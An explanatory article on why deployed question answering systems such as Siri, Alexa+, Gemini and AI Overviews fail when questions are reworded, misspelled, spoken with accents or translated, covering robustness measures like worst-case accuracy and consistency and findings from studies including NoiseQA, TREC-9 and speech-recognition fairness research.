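# Why deployed question answering systems fail on unusual questions, and how their robustness is measured and improved

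## How question answering systems work and what robustness means

A question answering system is software that answers a question in ordinary language, rather than only listing documents that might contain the answer. Examples include Siri, Alexa, the written summary at the top of a Google results page, and chatbots such as ChatGPT. These systems are deployed, meaning that the public uses them every day, whereas many systems in the research literature have only been used in the laboratory.

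Robustness is the degree to which a question answering system keeps answering correctly when the form or conditions of a question change. People word the same question in many ways, and they may mumble, misspell words, leave out a detail or assume something untrue. A phone assistant may give the right date for an eclipse but a wrong one when the user rephrases the question, even though it had access to the right date both times.

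Apple put Siri on the iPhone 4S in 2011, Amazon launched Alexa in 2014 and Google followed with Google Assistant in 2016. For most of the following decade, all three worked mainly by matching a request against a list of request types that engineers had prepared. By late 2026, the three companies had rebuilt or were replacing the assistants around language models, which are trained to predict text and write an answer one piece at a time. The older design is still in use, and the two designs fail in different ways.

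### One spoken question from start to finish

Someone might ask a phone or smart speaker, "When is the next solar eclipse?" Apple (2026) used nearly this question as an example when it announced its new version of Siri.

The first step is automatic speech recognition, which converts speech into text. The later steps usually work from this transcript, so if "solar eclipse" is transcribed as "solar clips", the rest of the system tries to answer the wrong question. Engineers commonly measure this step by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. One wrong word in this six-word question gives a rate of 17%, whether the word is "eclipse", which makes the question unanswerable, or "the", which makes no difference.

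Companies sometimes report which system's transcripts people prefer. Apple asked people to compare dictation from its newest on-device model with that from its previous system, and they preferred the new one on overall quality by 44.7% to 17.6%. They also judged punctuation, capital letters and layout, which matter for a written message but hardly at all for a question about an eclipse. "Meaning capture" is more relevant, and Apple reports that people preferred the new model on that too, but a preference between two transcripts doesn't measure how often either system loses the key word.

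The software then interprets the question. It has to work out that the user wants a date, that "next" means after today, and perhaps that the user wants an eclipse visible from where they are. The two designs differ most at this step.

Next, the system usually needs evidence, so it searches a collection or the web for passages likely to contain the answer. This step is called retrieval. Google's AI search features often run several related searches across subtopics and data sources instead of searching for the question as the user typed it, a method Google calls "query fan-out." The searches run in parallel, and the system then merges their results into one answer, Google Search director Nikola Todorovic explained, according to Search Engine Journal. For the eclipse question, one search might look for a table of dates and another for a map of where each eclipse is visible. Because the searches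 are based on the question, rewording it can bring back different pages even if the meaning stays the same.

Some of the evidence a question answering system needs may be stored on the user's own device. Bhutani (2026), in *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*, asked a test version of Apple's assistant to find a restaurant that an acquaintance had recommended by text message and check whether it would be open at the weekend. The assistant found the restaurant's name in an index of messages and emails on the phone, then ran a live web search for the opening hours. Given the same task, Google's Gemini found neither the message nor a test email about lunch, but it had no difficulty finding the opening hours. One reviewer's trial of unfinished software is weak evidence about which assistant is better, but it shows why testers need to know which step failed. Marking Gemini's whole response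 as wrong would have hidden the fact that its web search worked.

Once the system has found evidence, it either selects an answer, such as a stored reply, a database entry or a passage from a page, or uses a language model to write one. According to PPC Land, Google's ordinary ranking systems fetch pages from the index, and the model composes its answer from those pages instead of relying only on what it learned in training. This is usually called grounding. Amazon also adopted grounding for its rebuilt assistant, and signed up the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 other news outlets as sources. A grounded answer can still be wrong if the search returns unsuitable pages or the pages contain errors.

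In the last step, the system decides whether to give an answer at all. According to Google's guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results, appear only when Google's systems determine that a summary adds something to the ordinary results, and they "often don't trigger". When no summary appears, the user still has the links. A smart speaker without a screen can't show links, so it must answer, ask a question back, or abstain, which means declining to answer or replying that the answer is not known.

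### Two designs

An intent-based assistant assigns each request to one of a fixed list of request types, called intents, and fills in the details. For the eclipse question, the type might be "date of an astronomical event", with the details "solar eclipse" and "next". The assistant looks up the date and inserts it into a prepared sentence. But a user might instead ask, "How long until the moon blocks out the sun again?" If no engineer foresaw anything like that phrasing, the request may match nothing, or it may match the wrong type and produce a weather forecast. When nothing matches, the assistant typically searches the web and shows some links or reads out a snippet.

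*Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* (2025), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer Werner Vogels, describes the limits of this design. Outside developers who added abilities to the original Alexa had to anticipate exact phrases and keep long lists of them, while users had to remember a set formula for calling up each ability. Amazon loosened the formulas over the years, but pattern matching and sorting requests into intents remained the basic constraint. Daniel Rausch, who runs Alexa at Amazon, recalls in *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era* that comedy writers built a database of jokes and responses, and that a person wrote Alexa's reply to marriage proposals.

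This design helps with robustness because the same transcript and underlying data generally produce the same reply, and a tester can go through the list of request types one by one.

A language-model assistant has no such list. The model interprets whatever wording the user chooses, and may run a search before it answers. In Vogels's example, Amazon's new assistant, Alexa+, turns the request "I need some rustic white picture frames, around 11 by 17" into a structured product search, without anyone having had to anticipate that sentence. This flexibility makes the assistant less predictable. Rausch calls the new Alexa "a non-deterministic system", and Amazon acknowledged at the launch that language models often answer the same question differently.

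The designs overlap in practice. Alexa+ still relies on what Amazon calls "experts", which are bundles of systems, instructions and connections to outside services. Assistants also usually use many models. Rausch says Alexa uses over 70, with a routing system that picks one to suit each request. TechRadar's *I compared Siri AI to Gemini on Android* describes the same practice at Apple, which sends a query to one of several models on the phone or in the cloud without telling the user which.

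Routing matters for robustness because the router's input includes the user's own words, so a rephrased question could in principle go to a different model with different strengths. Apple's larger on-device model does something similar internally. Apple says the model has 20 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) but activates only 1 to 4 billion at a time, chosen based on the prompt. Testing is needed to show whether either mechanism makes answers less stable in practice.

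### Which products use which

Apple's rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, belongs to the language-model group. Apple released it on 14 September 2026 and added more languages on 26 October. According to iGeeksBlog's *Siri AI is finally here in iOS 27, but there's a catch*, the assistant is still a beta and needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later, although iOS 27 itself runs on phones back to the iPhone 11. Apple said in June that it would initially leave out iPhones in the EU and all devices in China.

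Test results for Google's Gemini can't be treated as results for Siri AI. Apple built the underlying models in collaboration with Google, but Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said Apple uses none of the models that Google supplies to its own customers, and none of Google Assistant (iPhone in Canada, 2026).

Alexa+ is Amazon's language-model assistant. All members of Amazon's Prime subscription can now use it at no extra charge, according to Hively (2026) in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*. Business Standard's *Amazon brings Alexa+ to India with Hindi support, free early access* describes a first release in India that must handle Hindi and English mixed within one sentence.

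Google is also partway through replacing its older Assistant with Gemini. It was due to start withdrawing Assistant from phones, tablets and paired devices on 4 September, leaving it only in cars with Google's software built in (Shah, 2026, *Google Assistant shuts down on devices as Gemini takes over*). By the end of that month, the switch to Gemini was rolling out widely (Li, 2026, *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android*). On home speakers and displays, switching to *Gemini for Home* remains optional until Google retires the old Assistant there on 2 August 2027 (Schenck, 2026, *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*). Until then, two speakers of the same model can use quite different designs to answer the same question.

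AI Overviews and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and the Gemini app are language-model systems as well, and the chatbots can search the web before they answer. Google alone offers several of these systems. On a Google Pixel phone, the search bar leads to an AI Overview, while holding down the power button brings up Gemini. Google also has a more conversational search page, AI Mode, and warns that AI Mode and AI Overviews may use different models and techniques, so their responses will vary. Anyone reporting a finding about "Google's answers" therefore needs to specify which system the tester used.

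### What counts as robust

Accuracy is the share of questions in a given set that a system answers correctly. Robustness is the degree to which the system keeps answering correctly when the questions change. For example, one system might get 80% of carefully typed questions right but only 60% of the same questions with everyday typing errors, while another gets 70% right on both. The first system is more accurate on the clean questions, but the second is more robust and is the better product for people who type carelessly.

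Changes to a system's input can be natural or deliberate. Natural variation comes from ordinary users, and includes accents, typing errors, regional words and questions that start in the middle. In a deliberate attack, someone searches for wording that makes the system fail, or plants a misleading page for it to find. Robustness to natural variation is measured by how often the system fails on a representative sample of real questions. Good results on this measure are weak evidence of safety against attack, because an attacker needs only one failure and can keep trying until one turns up. A successful attack may also use a string of words that no honest user would type.

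It also matters whether the change to the question should change the answer. "What date is the next eclipse of the sun?" is a paraphrase of the original question, meaning that it uses different words but has the same meaning and the same correct answer. "When was the last solar eclipse?" keeps most of the words but needs a different answer. A good system has to keep its answer for the first and change it for the second. Testing only with paraphrases would reward a system that ignored changes in meaning. Some questions are hard to classify. "When can I next see a solar eclipse?" sounds like a paraphrase, but its answer depends on where the speaker lives.

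### Three measures and a worked example

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a question or its evidence, made to see whether the system's answer changes. Suppose a test set has *n* questions, each in *m* versions, with the original as version 1. Let *c*(*i*, *j*) be 1 if the system answers version *j* of question *i* correctly, and 0 if it doesn't. The accuracy on version *j*, written *A*(*j*), is the sum of *c*(*i*, *j*) over all the questions, divided by *n*.

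The accuracy drop is accuracy on the original questions minus accuracy on their altered versions:

accuracy drop = *A*(1) − average of *A*(2), …, *A*(*m*)

Worst-case accuracy is the share of questions that the system answers correctly in every tested version. The product below is 1 only if every factor is 1:

worst-case accuracy = (1/*n*) × sum over *i* of [*c*(*i*, 1) × *c*(*i*, 2) × … × *c*(*i*, *m*)]

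Consistency ignores correctness. Let *s*(*i*) be 1 if question *i* gets the same answer in every version, right or wrong, and 0 otherwise:

consistency = (1/*n*) × sum over *i* of *s*(*i*)

The first two formulas also work for changes that should alter the answer, if the tester marks each version against its own correct answer. Consistency makes sense only for changes that should not alter the answer. Measuring it also requires a rule for when two answers count as the same, since a language model may write "2 August" once and "the second of August" the next time.

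The accuracy drop is the simplest of the three measures and the easiest to misread. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 original questions correctly. After the questions are reworded, it gets eight of those wrong but gets eight others right. The accuracy drop is zero, even though 16 of the 100 answers changed between right and wrong. Worst-case accuracy is 72%, because the system answered only 72 questions correctly in both wordings.

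The accuracy drop is also zero for a system that is right 90% of the time on each of five versions of every question. The share of questions it gets right in all five versions depends on how the errors overlap. If the errors always fall on the same questions, the share is 90%. If the errors are independent, so that failing one version makes failing another neither more nor less likely, the share is 0.9^5, or 59%. If the system never fails more than one version of the same question, the errors are spread over half of the questions, and the share is 50%.

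| How the errors fall | Accuracy on each version | Worst-case accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on the same questions | 90% | 90% | 90% to 100% |
| Independently | 90% | 59% | about 59% |
| Never twice on one question | 90% | 50% | 50% |

The range in the first row depends on whether the system repeats the same wrong answer on the questions it fails. If each question has one correct answer, consistency can't be lower than worst-case accuracy, and the gap between them is the share of questions on which the system gives the same wrong answer every time. On questions that have an answer, a system that always replied "I don't know" would score 100% for consistency and 0% for worst-case accuracy.

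Someone who asks each question once, in a randomly chosen version, gets a right answer 90% of the time in every row. But people don't choose their wording at random. If one of the five versions is how speakers of a certain dialect talk, and the system scores 60% on it and 97.5% on the other four, those speakers get wrong answers much more often, even though the average is still 90%. So it is worth publishing the accuracy on each version alongside any summary.

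Worst-case accuracy also depends on how many versions of each question the tester tries. With ten versions and independent errors, the 59% falls to 35%, even though the system is the same. Published figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of versions and similar kinds of change. Adding a version can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, so any measured score is an upper limit on the system's worst-case accuracy across all the ways people might ask.

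## Errors from speech recognition, typing and translation

Errors can enter a question before the system starts to interpret it. A speech recogniser may transcribe a word incorrectly, the user may hit the wrong key, or a translation program may choose the wrong sense of a word. These errors can then affect the answer. If a recogniser turns "Celexa", an antidepressant, into "Celebrex", a painkiller, the system retrieves pages about Celebrex, and the user may get an accurate, well-sourced answer about the wrong drug.

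### Why word error rate can mislead

As a formula, word error rate is:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of wrong, missing and added words, and *N* is the number of words spoken. The rate can go above 100% because added words count as errors.

Word error rate counts every word equally, so the more useful of two transcripts can get the worse score. "What is the dose of Celexa for an adult" has nine words, so a transcript with "Celebrex" in place of "Celexa" has a word error rate of 1/9, or 11%. Another recogniser might produce "what dose of Celexa for adult", which leaves out three words and has a rate of 33%, but most systems could still answer the question correctly from it.

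An average error rate also doesn't show how the errors are spread across questions. If people ask ten-word questions, a rate of 10% could mean that every question has one wrong word, or that nine questions out of ten are perfect and every word of the tenth is wrong. Testers have to run the whole system and mark its answers to find out how much harm the errors do.

### Spoken, typed and translated questions compared

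*NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) ran this kind of test with 1,190 English questions about Wikipedia passages. Each model received the right passage and had to pick out the words that answered the question, so the test did not involve searching. The researchers altered only the questions.

For the spoken version, three people read the questions aloud and Google's speech recogniser transcribed them. For the typed version, three people retyped the questions without seeing what they had typed, so they couldn't correct their typos. For the translated version, the researchers used Google Translate to turn professional translations of the questions in ten languages back into English.

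They tested four models that were well known at the time: BiDAF, its extension BiDAF-ELMo, and the early language models BERT and RoBERTa. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Original questions | Spoken | Translated from German | Typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 72.0 | 57.6 | 66.9 | 68.3 |
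| BiDAF-ELMo | 75.4 | 62.5 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| BERT | 84.7 | 67.1 | 80.0 | 81.8 |
| RoBERTa | 84.4 | 73.6 | 82.1 | 83.4 |
| Average loss | – | 13.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

Speech recognition errors lowered scores by far the most. BERT and RoBERTa scored almost the same on the original questions, but RoBERTa scored 6.5 points higher on the spoken ones. A developer who compared them only on the original questions could easily have picked the less robust model.

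Some of BERT's loss came from missing punctuation, which recognisers typically leave out, rather than from misheard words. Removing the punctuation from the original questions lowered BERT's score by 5.1 points. Adding a question mark to the end of each transcript recovered 6.5 points.

The researchers also examined 50 questions that BERT answered correctly as written but not when transcribed from speech. In 14% of them only the punctuation differed, while 28% had become meaningless. The recogniser added a name in 12% and dropped one in 10%. In one transcript, "Panthers defense players" became "Santa's defense players".

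The choice of recogniser also mattered. Kaldi, an open-source recogniser, replaces any word outside its vocabulary with a marker for "unknown". BERT scored 43.6 with Kaldi's transcripts, against 67.1 with Google's.

Researchers often make spoken test questions with a synthetic voice because it's cheaper than recording people. When Ravichander and colleagues tried this, the average loss was 5.3 points, compared with 13.9 for human recordings. The synthetic voice was clear and had a US accent, which the recogniser handled best. A benchmark that relies on such voices probably understates how much trouble real speakers have.

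The loss from translation depended heavily on the language. BERT lost 4.7 points on questions translated from German and 13.6 on those from Thai. Measured by word error rate, the translated questions differed more from the originals than the spoken ones did (43% against 31%). But BERT lost less on each of the ten languages than on speech, because a translation can change many words and keep the meaning.

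Other translations reversed the meaning. "What earlier market did the Grainger Market replace?" became "Which earlier market replaced Granger's market?" after translation into Hindi and back. A Hindi speaker checked 100 questions that BERT got wrong only after translation, and found swapped roles like this in 10% of them. In 30%, the translation was a sound paraphrase with the same answer, so the error came from BERT rather than the translation.

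Retraining recovered some of the lost performance. After the researchers added simulated speech errors to BERT's training questions, its score on the spoken questions rose from 67.1 to 75.9, while its score on the original questions fell by just over one point.

The exact losses apply to 2021 systems. Today's much stronger language models can often guess what the speaker said from a garbled transcript. But if the speaker said "Celexa", the transcript reads "Celebrex", and nothing else in the conversation hints at the right drug, even a perfect model cannot recover it.

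### How spoken searches differ from typed ones

The volunteers in these tests read out questions that someone else had written, whereas real users make up their questions as they speak and word them differently. In *Searching by Talking*, Guy (2016) compared 500,000 spoken searches with 500,000 typed ones, all from Yahoo's mobile search app in the United States in 2015.

The spoken searches averaged 4.2 words and the typed ones 3.2. About 10% of the spoken searches began with a question word such as "what" or "how", compared with 4% of the typed ones. One person typed "fishing license senior citizen" and another said "if you're 65 years old do you need a fishing license", and both reached the same page. Guy chose that pair for its contrast, and 13% of the spoken searches were identical to a typed search in the sample. Among searches of the same length, the spoken ones still had fewer nouns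 and more words like "the" and "my".

Spoken requests are longer and more conversational than typed searches, so a test set of typed searches poorly represents what people say to an assistant. Engineers building the intent-based assistants described in the previous section also have more phrasings to anticipate. Spontaneous speech contains hesitations and false starts too, which some systems remove automatically before they interpret the question.

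Guy worked from transcripts, so the recogniser's mistakes are mixed in with the users' own words. The recogniser often wrote "end" for "and", as in "can i eat onions end garlic while breast-feeding". The searches are also over a decade old, and people used to talking with chatbots may now ask longer questions.

### Accents and dialects

Recognisers make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) ran recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser had the lowest error rates, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%.

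The difference was larger among the worst transcripts. The word error rate was above 50% for 23% of clips of Black speakers, but only 1.6% of clips of white speakers.

The white speakers were all from California and the Black speakers all from the eastern United States, so regional speech may account for some of the gap. The researchers also compared error rates on 206 short phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that Black and white speakers of the same gender and similar age had both said. The gap was about as large on these phrases, with Microsoft's error rate at 13% for Black speakers and 7% for white speakers. Vocabulary and grammar can't explain this gap, because the words were identical. The likely cause is that the companies trained their recognisers on too few recordings of Black speakers.

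A higher word error rate doesn't reliably mean worse answers. For *SD-QA*, Faisal, Keshava and colleagues (2021) had 255 people read questions aloud in 24 dialects of Arabic, Bengali, English, Kiswahili and Korean. They passed Google's transcripts to an answering model built on a multilingual version of BERT. The average F1 score fell from 37.3 with the correct text to 33.3 with the transcripts for English, and from 57.1 to 43.2 for Kiswahili.

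In Kiswahili, the recogniser made over a fifth fewer errors on Kenyan speakers than on Tanzanian speakers, but answers to the Kenyans' questions scored only 1.8 points higher. Algerian speakers had the highest word error rate of the seven Arabic groups, yet the answers to their questions got no worse. On a second set of questions, answers got worse for every dialect.

Speech recognisers made for a region don't always work better for the people who live there. Google's Kenyan English version had a lower error rate on Kenyan speakers than its US version did (11% against 14%). But its Indian English version had a higher error rate than the US version on speakers from northern India (17% against 14%).

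Larger recognisers and more training data have not closed the gaps in error rate between accents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025. In each of eight sets of recordings, they compared a standard accent, usually mainstream US English, with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between US and Vietnamese-accented English. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets.

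Some later recognisers were much worse than earlier ones for particular accents. On one set of sentences, the error rate for speakers whose first language is Nkore, from Uganda, was 65 points higher with MMS, which Meta built to cover a very large number of languages, than with an earlier version of OpenAI's Whisper. A developer who switches to a newer recogniser therefore can't assume that every user will benefit. Developers may not notice the problem, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations on English recordings described in these recognisers' technical reports took accents into account.

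In *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025), researchers retrained speech recognisers to even out their errors across 26 groups of second-language speakers. This helped, but one large version of Meta's Seamless still had a gap of 28.5 points between the best-served and worst-served groups.

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine publicly downloadable speech recognisers on recordings of Americans who all read the same sentences. All nine had their highest error rate for Black speakers. The most accurate recogniser, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had a word error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers.

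Those rates are far lower than in 2020, though read speech is also easier to transcribe than conversation. The gap between the groups has shrunk in percentage points, but the ratio has grown from about two to three. The recogniser would look much fairer if only the gap were reported than if only the ratio were, so it's better to publish the error rate for each group.

Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) warn in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* that studies comparing groups of speakers use inconsistent methods, and that a careless analysis of the same recordings can lead to wrong conclusions. For example, two groups may also differ in age or first language. Herron and colleagues recommend breaking the results down by every available variable.

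### Models that take audio directly

Many recognisers contain a language model of some kind, which helps them choose likely words when the sound is unclear but can also lead them to produce fluent sentences that nobody spoke. When an Indian-accented speaker said "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys", the largest version of Whisper that Ginjala and colleagues tested wrote "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". On Indian-accented speech, this version had a word error rate of 19.0%, with added words making up about half of the errors, while a version half its size had a rate of 13.2%. Fluent errors are especially risky for question answering because they give the assistant no obvious sign that it should ask the user to repeat the question, as it might if the question were garbled.

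Some newer models can answer directly from a recording, without a fixed transcript. Software converts the sound into a series of lists of numbers, called embeddings, and feeds these to the language model in the same way as text.

A model that takes audio directly doesn't have to settle on one spelling and discard the audio before interpreting the question. If "Celexa" was unclear but the user mentioned depression a minute earlier, the model can use both the sound and the conversation to identify the drug. It can also use intonation, which may help it recognize a question without a question mark. But it can still get words wrong, and without a transcript it's harder for testers to tell whether an error came from recognizing the speech or answering the question.

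Five of the nine speech recognisers in Ginjala's tests feed audio into a language model, but produce transcripts instead of answers. On the same recordings of Indian-accented speech, each of the five added fewer than 3.1 words per 100 spoken, compared with 9.6 for the largest Whisper model. So connecting a recogniser to a large language model doesn't necessarily make it invent more words.

How heavily the software compresses the audio may matter more. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B compresses it only lightly, and its error rate on the accent it recognized worst was 1.8 times its rate on the one it recognized best. Granite-Speech-2B is similar in size but compresses heavily, and its ratio was 3.3. However, Granite had the lower ratio between ethnic groups, so compression can't be the whole explanation.

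Tests on clean recordings can also make an assistant seem fairer across accents than it is in a noisy place such as a kitchen. Adding moderate background noise raised Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate for Indian accents from 7.8% to 11.3%, while the rate for Canadian accents fell slightly.

All these figures are about transcripts. To measure the effect on answers, testers need to ask the same model the same questions in typed and spoken form, recorded by speakers with a range of accents, and report the accuracy drop for each accent.

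### Why spelling errors cause trouble

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are common words and word fragments from a fixed list. A common word like "eclipse" may be a single token. The misspelling "eclpise" is unlikely to be on the list, so the software might split it into "ec", "lp" and "ise". The model learned about eclipses mainly from text containing the usual token, so it has to infer the meaning of the misspelling from fragments that also appear in unrelated words.

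The rest of the question often makes a misspelled word clear. In "when is the next solar eclpise", the word "solar" leaves little doubt about what the user wants. A misspelled surname or drug name is harder to correct, because the surrounding words may fit hundreds of names. It can also lead the system to retrieve the wrong pages as evidence.

Ravichander and colleagues found that the number and position of typing errors strongly affected scores. When they replaced a letter with one from a neighbouring key in about a quarter of the words, the four models lost 11.1 points on average, compared with 2.4 points for errors from real typing. Errors in all the nouns and adjectives lowered BERT's score by 11.7 points, while errors in all the function words, such as "the" and "and", lowered it by 6.7. BiDAF also takes in individual letters but lost about as much as BERT, so unfamiliar word pieces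 can't be the only cause.

The 2.4-point figure may be too low for ordinary use, because the people who retyped the questions could see the correct spelling. The researchers also found 124 errors in 150 questions from Yahoo Answers. They judged that only 31 were typing slips and that users could have believed the rest were correct. Many of these were missing or misplaced apostrophes, which are unlikely to change an answer, but others were misspellings such as "warrenty".

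A spellchecker recovered 1.4 of the 2.8 points that BERT lost on the typed questions. Spellcheckers tend to miss typing errors that produce another real word, such as "form" for "from", and they can add errors by changing an unfamiliar name into a familiar word.

Current models were trained on far more informal text than BERT was, so they probably handle everyday typing errors better, though we can't tell from the 2021 tests how much better. Rare names are likely to remain a weak point, since even their correct spellings may appear only a few times in the training data.

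## Questions reworded without a change of meaning

A system can receive every word of a question correctly and still answer it wrong because the user phrased it in an unexpected way. As early as 2000, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested dozens of question answering systems on questions that its staff had reworded without changing the meaning.

### Five ways to ask about Jane Goodall

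TREC-9, the ninth in a series of evaluations in which research groups try their systems on the same tasks, included a test with reworded questions. The systems had to find short answers in almost a million news documents. According to NIST's *TREC-9 QA Data* (2002), the original questions came from the logs of Microsoft's Encarta encyclopedia and the Excite search engine. NIST's assessors then wrote extra versions that asked the same thing with a different sentence structure.

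The assessors wrote 193 rewordings of 54 questions. They reworded "Who was Jane Goodall?" as "What is Jane Goodall famous for?", "What is Jane Goodall known for?", "Why is Jane Goodall famous?" and "What made Jane Goodall famous?" A system that could find an article about her research on chimpanzees should have been able to answer all five versions.

Most systems of the time did poorly however the questions were worded. The best one answered about 65% of the questions and the next best about 42%, according to NIST's *Proceedings* (2000).

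NIST's *Variants*, a short summary of the results, gives two reasons why rewording affected some systems. First, they failed to work out what type of answer the user wanted. For example, a system might recognise "How tall is X?" as a question about height but not "X is how tall?" Second, different wordings led them to retrieve different documents. "Where is your corpus callosum?" and "What part of your body contains the corpus callosum?" share a rare term, but the other words also influence the search.

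Other systems gave stable answers, either by converting every wording into a common internal form or by storing answers and reusing them for similar questions. Reusing answers makes a system more consistent but not more accurate. The system also needs a good rule for which questions count as similar, or it may give the date of the last eclipse to someone asking about the next one.

Diekema, Liu and colleagues (2000), in *Question Answering*, examined how the rewordings affected the system they had built at Syracuse University. Results differed between wordings for 29 of the 54 questions. The wording made no difference for the other 25, mostly because the system found no correct answer to any of the assessors' wordings.

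Extra or missing words explained all of the variation in 12 of the 29 sets and part of it in another seven. Most questions were short, so each word strongly influenced the search for an answer. In 14 sets, some of the variation came from the software's guess about the expected type of answer, which it based on clues such as the opening words. It usually took "who" to mean that the user wanted a person's name. That works for "Who created the Muppets?" but not for "Who is Colin Powell?", which calls for a description.

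The system found a correct answer to 44% of questions when it identified the right type, 31% when it identified no type, and 15% when it chose the wrong one. A wrong guess seems to have done more harm than no guess, although the misclassified questions may have been harder.

Some of the variation came from inconsistent marking. In seven sets, the assessors accepted an answer to one wording of a question and rejected the same answer to another. This can make a system look more sensitive to wording than it is.

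### Missing the request type

An intent-based assistant also has to classify a question before it can answer it. In *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise*, Krone, Sengupta and Mansour (2021), all then at Amazon, tested how well such assistants handle six variations that are common in real conversations with them.

Researchers trained a classifier built on BERT, an early language model, to identify the type of each request and extract its details. The requests came from two public collections. ATIS covers air travel and has 20 request types, and Snips comes from a voice assistant and has seven. Annotators then reworded the test requests but left details such as city names unchanged. For example, they used a synonym to change "Book a flight from San Jose to NYC" to "reserve a flight from San Jose to NYC", and they paraphrased it as "can you book me a flight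 from San Jose to NYC". Software added misspellings and capital letters.

The table gives the percentage of requests that the classifier assigned to the right type. The scores before the change vary because the annotators could not apply every change to every request.

| Change | ATIS, before | ATIS, after | Snips, before | Snips, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 96.9 | 57.6 | 98.8 | 98.3 |
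| All capital letters | 98.8 | 73.1 | 99.0 | 23.3 |
| Abbreviations | 96.0 | 86.5 | 97.9 | 96.9 |
| Paraphrases | 97.1 | 90.9 | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Misspellings | 98.8 | 97.3 | 99.0 | 98.7 |
| Different word forms | 98.0 | 97.1 | 98.0 | 96.9 |

Replacing words with synonyms lowered the classifier's score on ATIS by 39 points because it had learned to associate single words with request types. It associated "flights" with questions about flights and "planes" with questions about aircraft models, so swapping one for the other often changed the predicted type even when the user meant the same thing. Full paraphrases lowered the score less, probably because many kept the important noun, as "can you book me a flight" does.

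The same synonym test barely affected the classifier on Snips. Krone and colleagues suggest this is because the Snips requests are more varied. With the details left out, they contain 842 different words, compared with 430 in ATIS. Adding synonyms to the ATIS training requests raised accuracy on requests reworded with synonyms from 57.6% to 90.4%. Adding machine-made paraphrases, however, didn't improve accuracy on paraphrased requests, which stayed at about 91%.

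Capital letters don't change a question's meaning, but this version of BERT has no single token for "WOULD", so it splits the word into fragments, as it would a misspelling. Putting half of the training text into capitals removed almost all of the resulting errors in choosing the request type.

An assistant can also identify the right request type but get the details wrong. On ATIS, misspellings lowered accuracy on the request type by only 1.5 points, but they lowered the F1 score for the details from 95.6 to 87.0. The classifier did especially poorly on misspelled times of day, such as "nite" for "night". A traveller who made that mistake might get flights for the wrong part of the day.

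### Hand-written patterns and trained models compared

Engineers can also handwrite patterns that match particular words and phrases. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) compared this approach with a newer language model. Its system answers questions about how an image classifier makes decisions, such as "What percentage of bedroom images contain both bed and wall?" It turns each question into a database query, using 24 templates that work much like request types.

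The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, on 50,000 questions that software had generated from the templates. On 500 new questions of the same kind, the model got 95.2% right and the hand-written patterns got 74.4%. The researchers then altered the questions in seven ways, with these results:

| Change | Trained model, % correct | Hand-written patterns, % correct |
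|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 89.3 | 72.0 |
| Unnecessary extra words | 86.6 | 80.8 |
| Spelling errors | 79.6 | 48.7 |
| Shortened to note form | 75.3 | 74.9 |
| Words in the wrong order | 73.4 | 67.2 |
| Faulty grammar | 67.9 | 84.3 |
| Words left out | 42.6 | 39.9 |

The model's largest advantage was on spelling errors. A pattern that looks for "bedroom" can't match "bedrrom" unless an engineer adds a spelling corrector, but the model usually recognised the word.

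The patterns did much better on questions with faulty grammar, because they match a few key words and ignore the rest. Vasu and Mangannavar call this "deafness to syntax" and argue that it isn't real robustness. Even so, the patterns were more likely to answer an ungrammatical question correctly. But software that ignores most of a sentence will also miss small words that change the meaning.

The model's accuracy fell to 45.1% on phrasings unlike any in the training questions. It correctly answered 90% of the questions nested inside other questions, but only 12% of the 34 informal ones, such as those beginning "yo how many". Every query it produced for the informal questions ran without an error, so a user would have received a normal-looking answer, usually a wrong one, with no sign of a mistake.

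This model had learned its task from artificial questions in a fairly uniform style, so these results don't show that language models in general fail on slang. On 300 questions that combined unfamiliar phrasings with unfamiliar kinds of query, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma got 35.0% right, and a version three times its size did no better, at 34.3%. As with ATIS, the variety of the training questions seems to have mattered more than the size of the model.

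### Why a language model's answer depends on the wording

A chatbot's answer also depends on the exact words of the question. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability based on all the text so far. For an answer made up of the tokens *a*(1), *a*(2), …, *a*(*k*), the probability of the whole answer is:

*P*(answer | question) = *P*(*a*(1) | question) × *P*(*a*(2) | question, *a*(1)) × … × *P*(*a*(*k*) | question, *a*(1), …, *a*(*k* − 1))

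Every factor in the calculation depends on the exact wording of the question, so two paraphrases can give different probabilities, and usually do.

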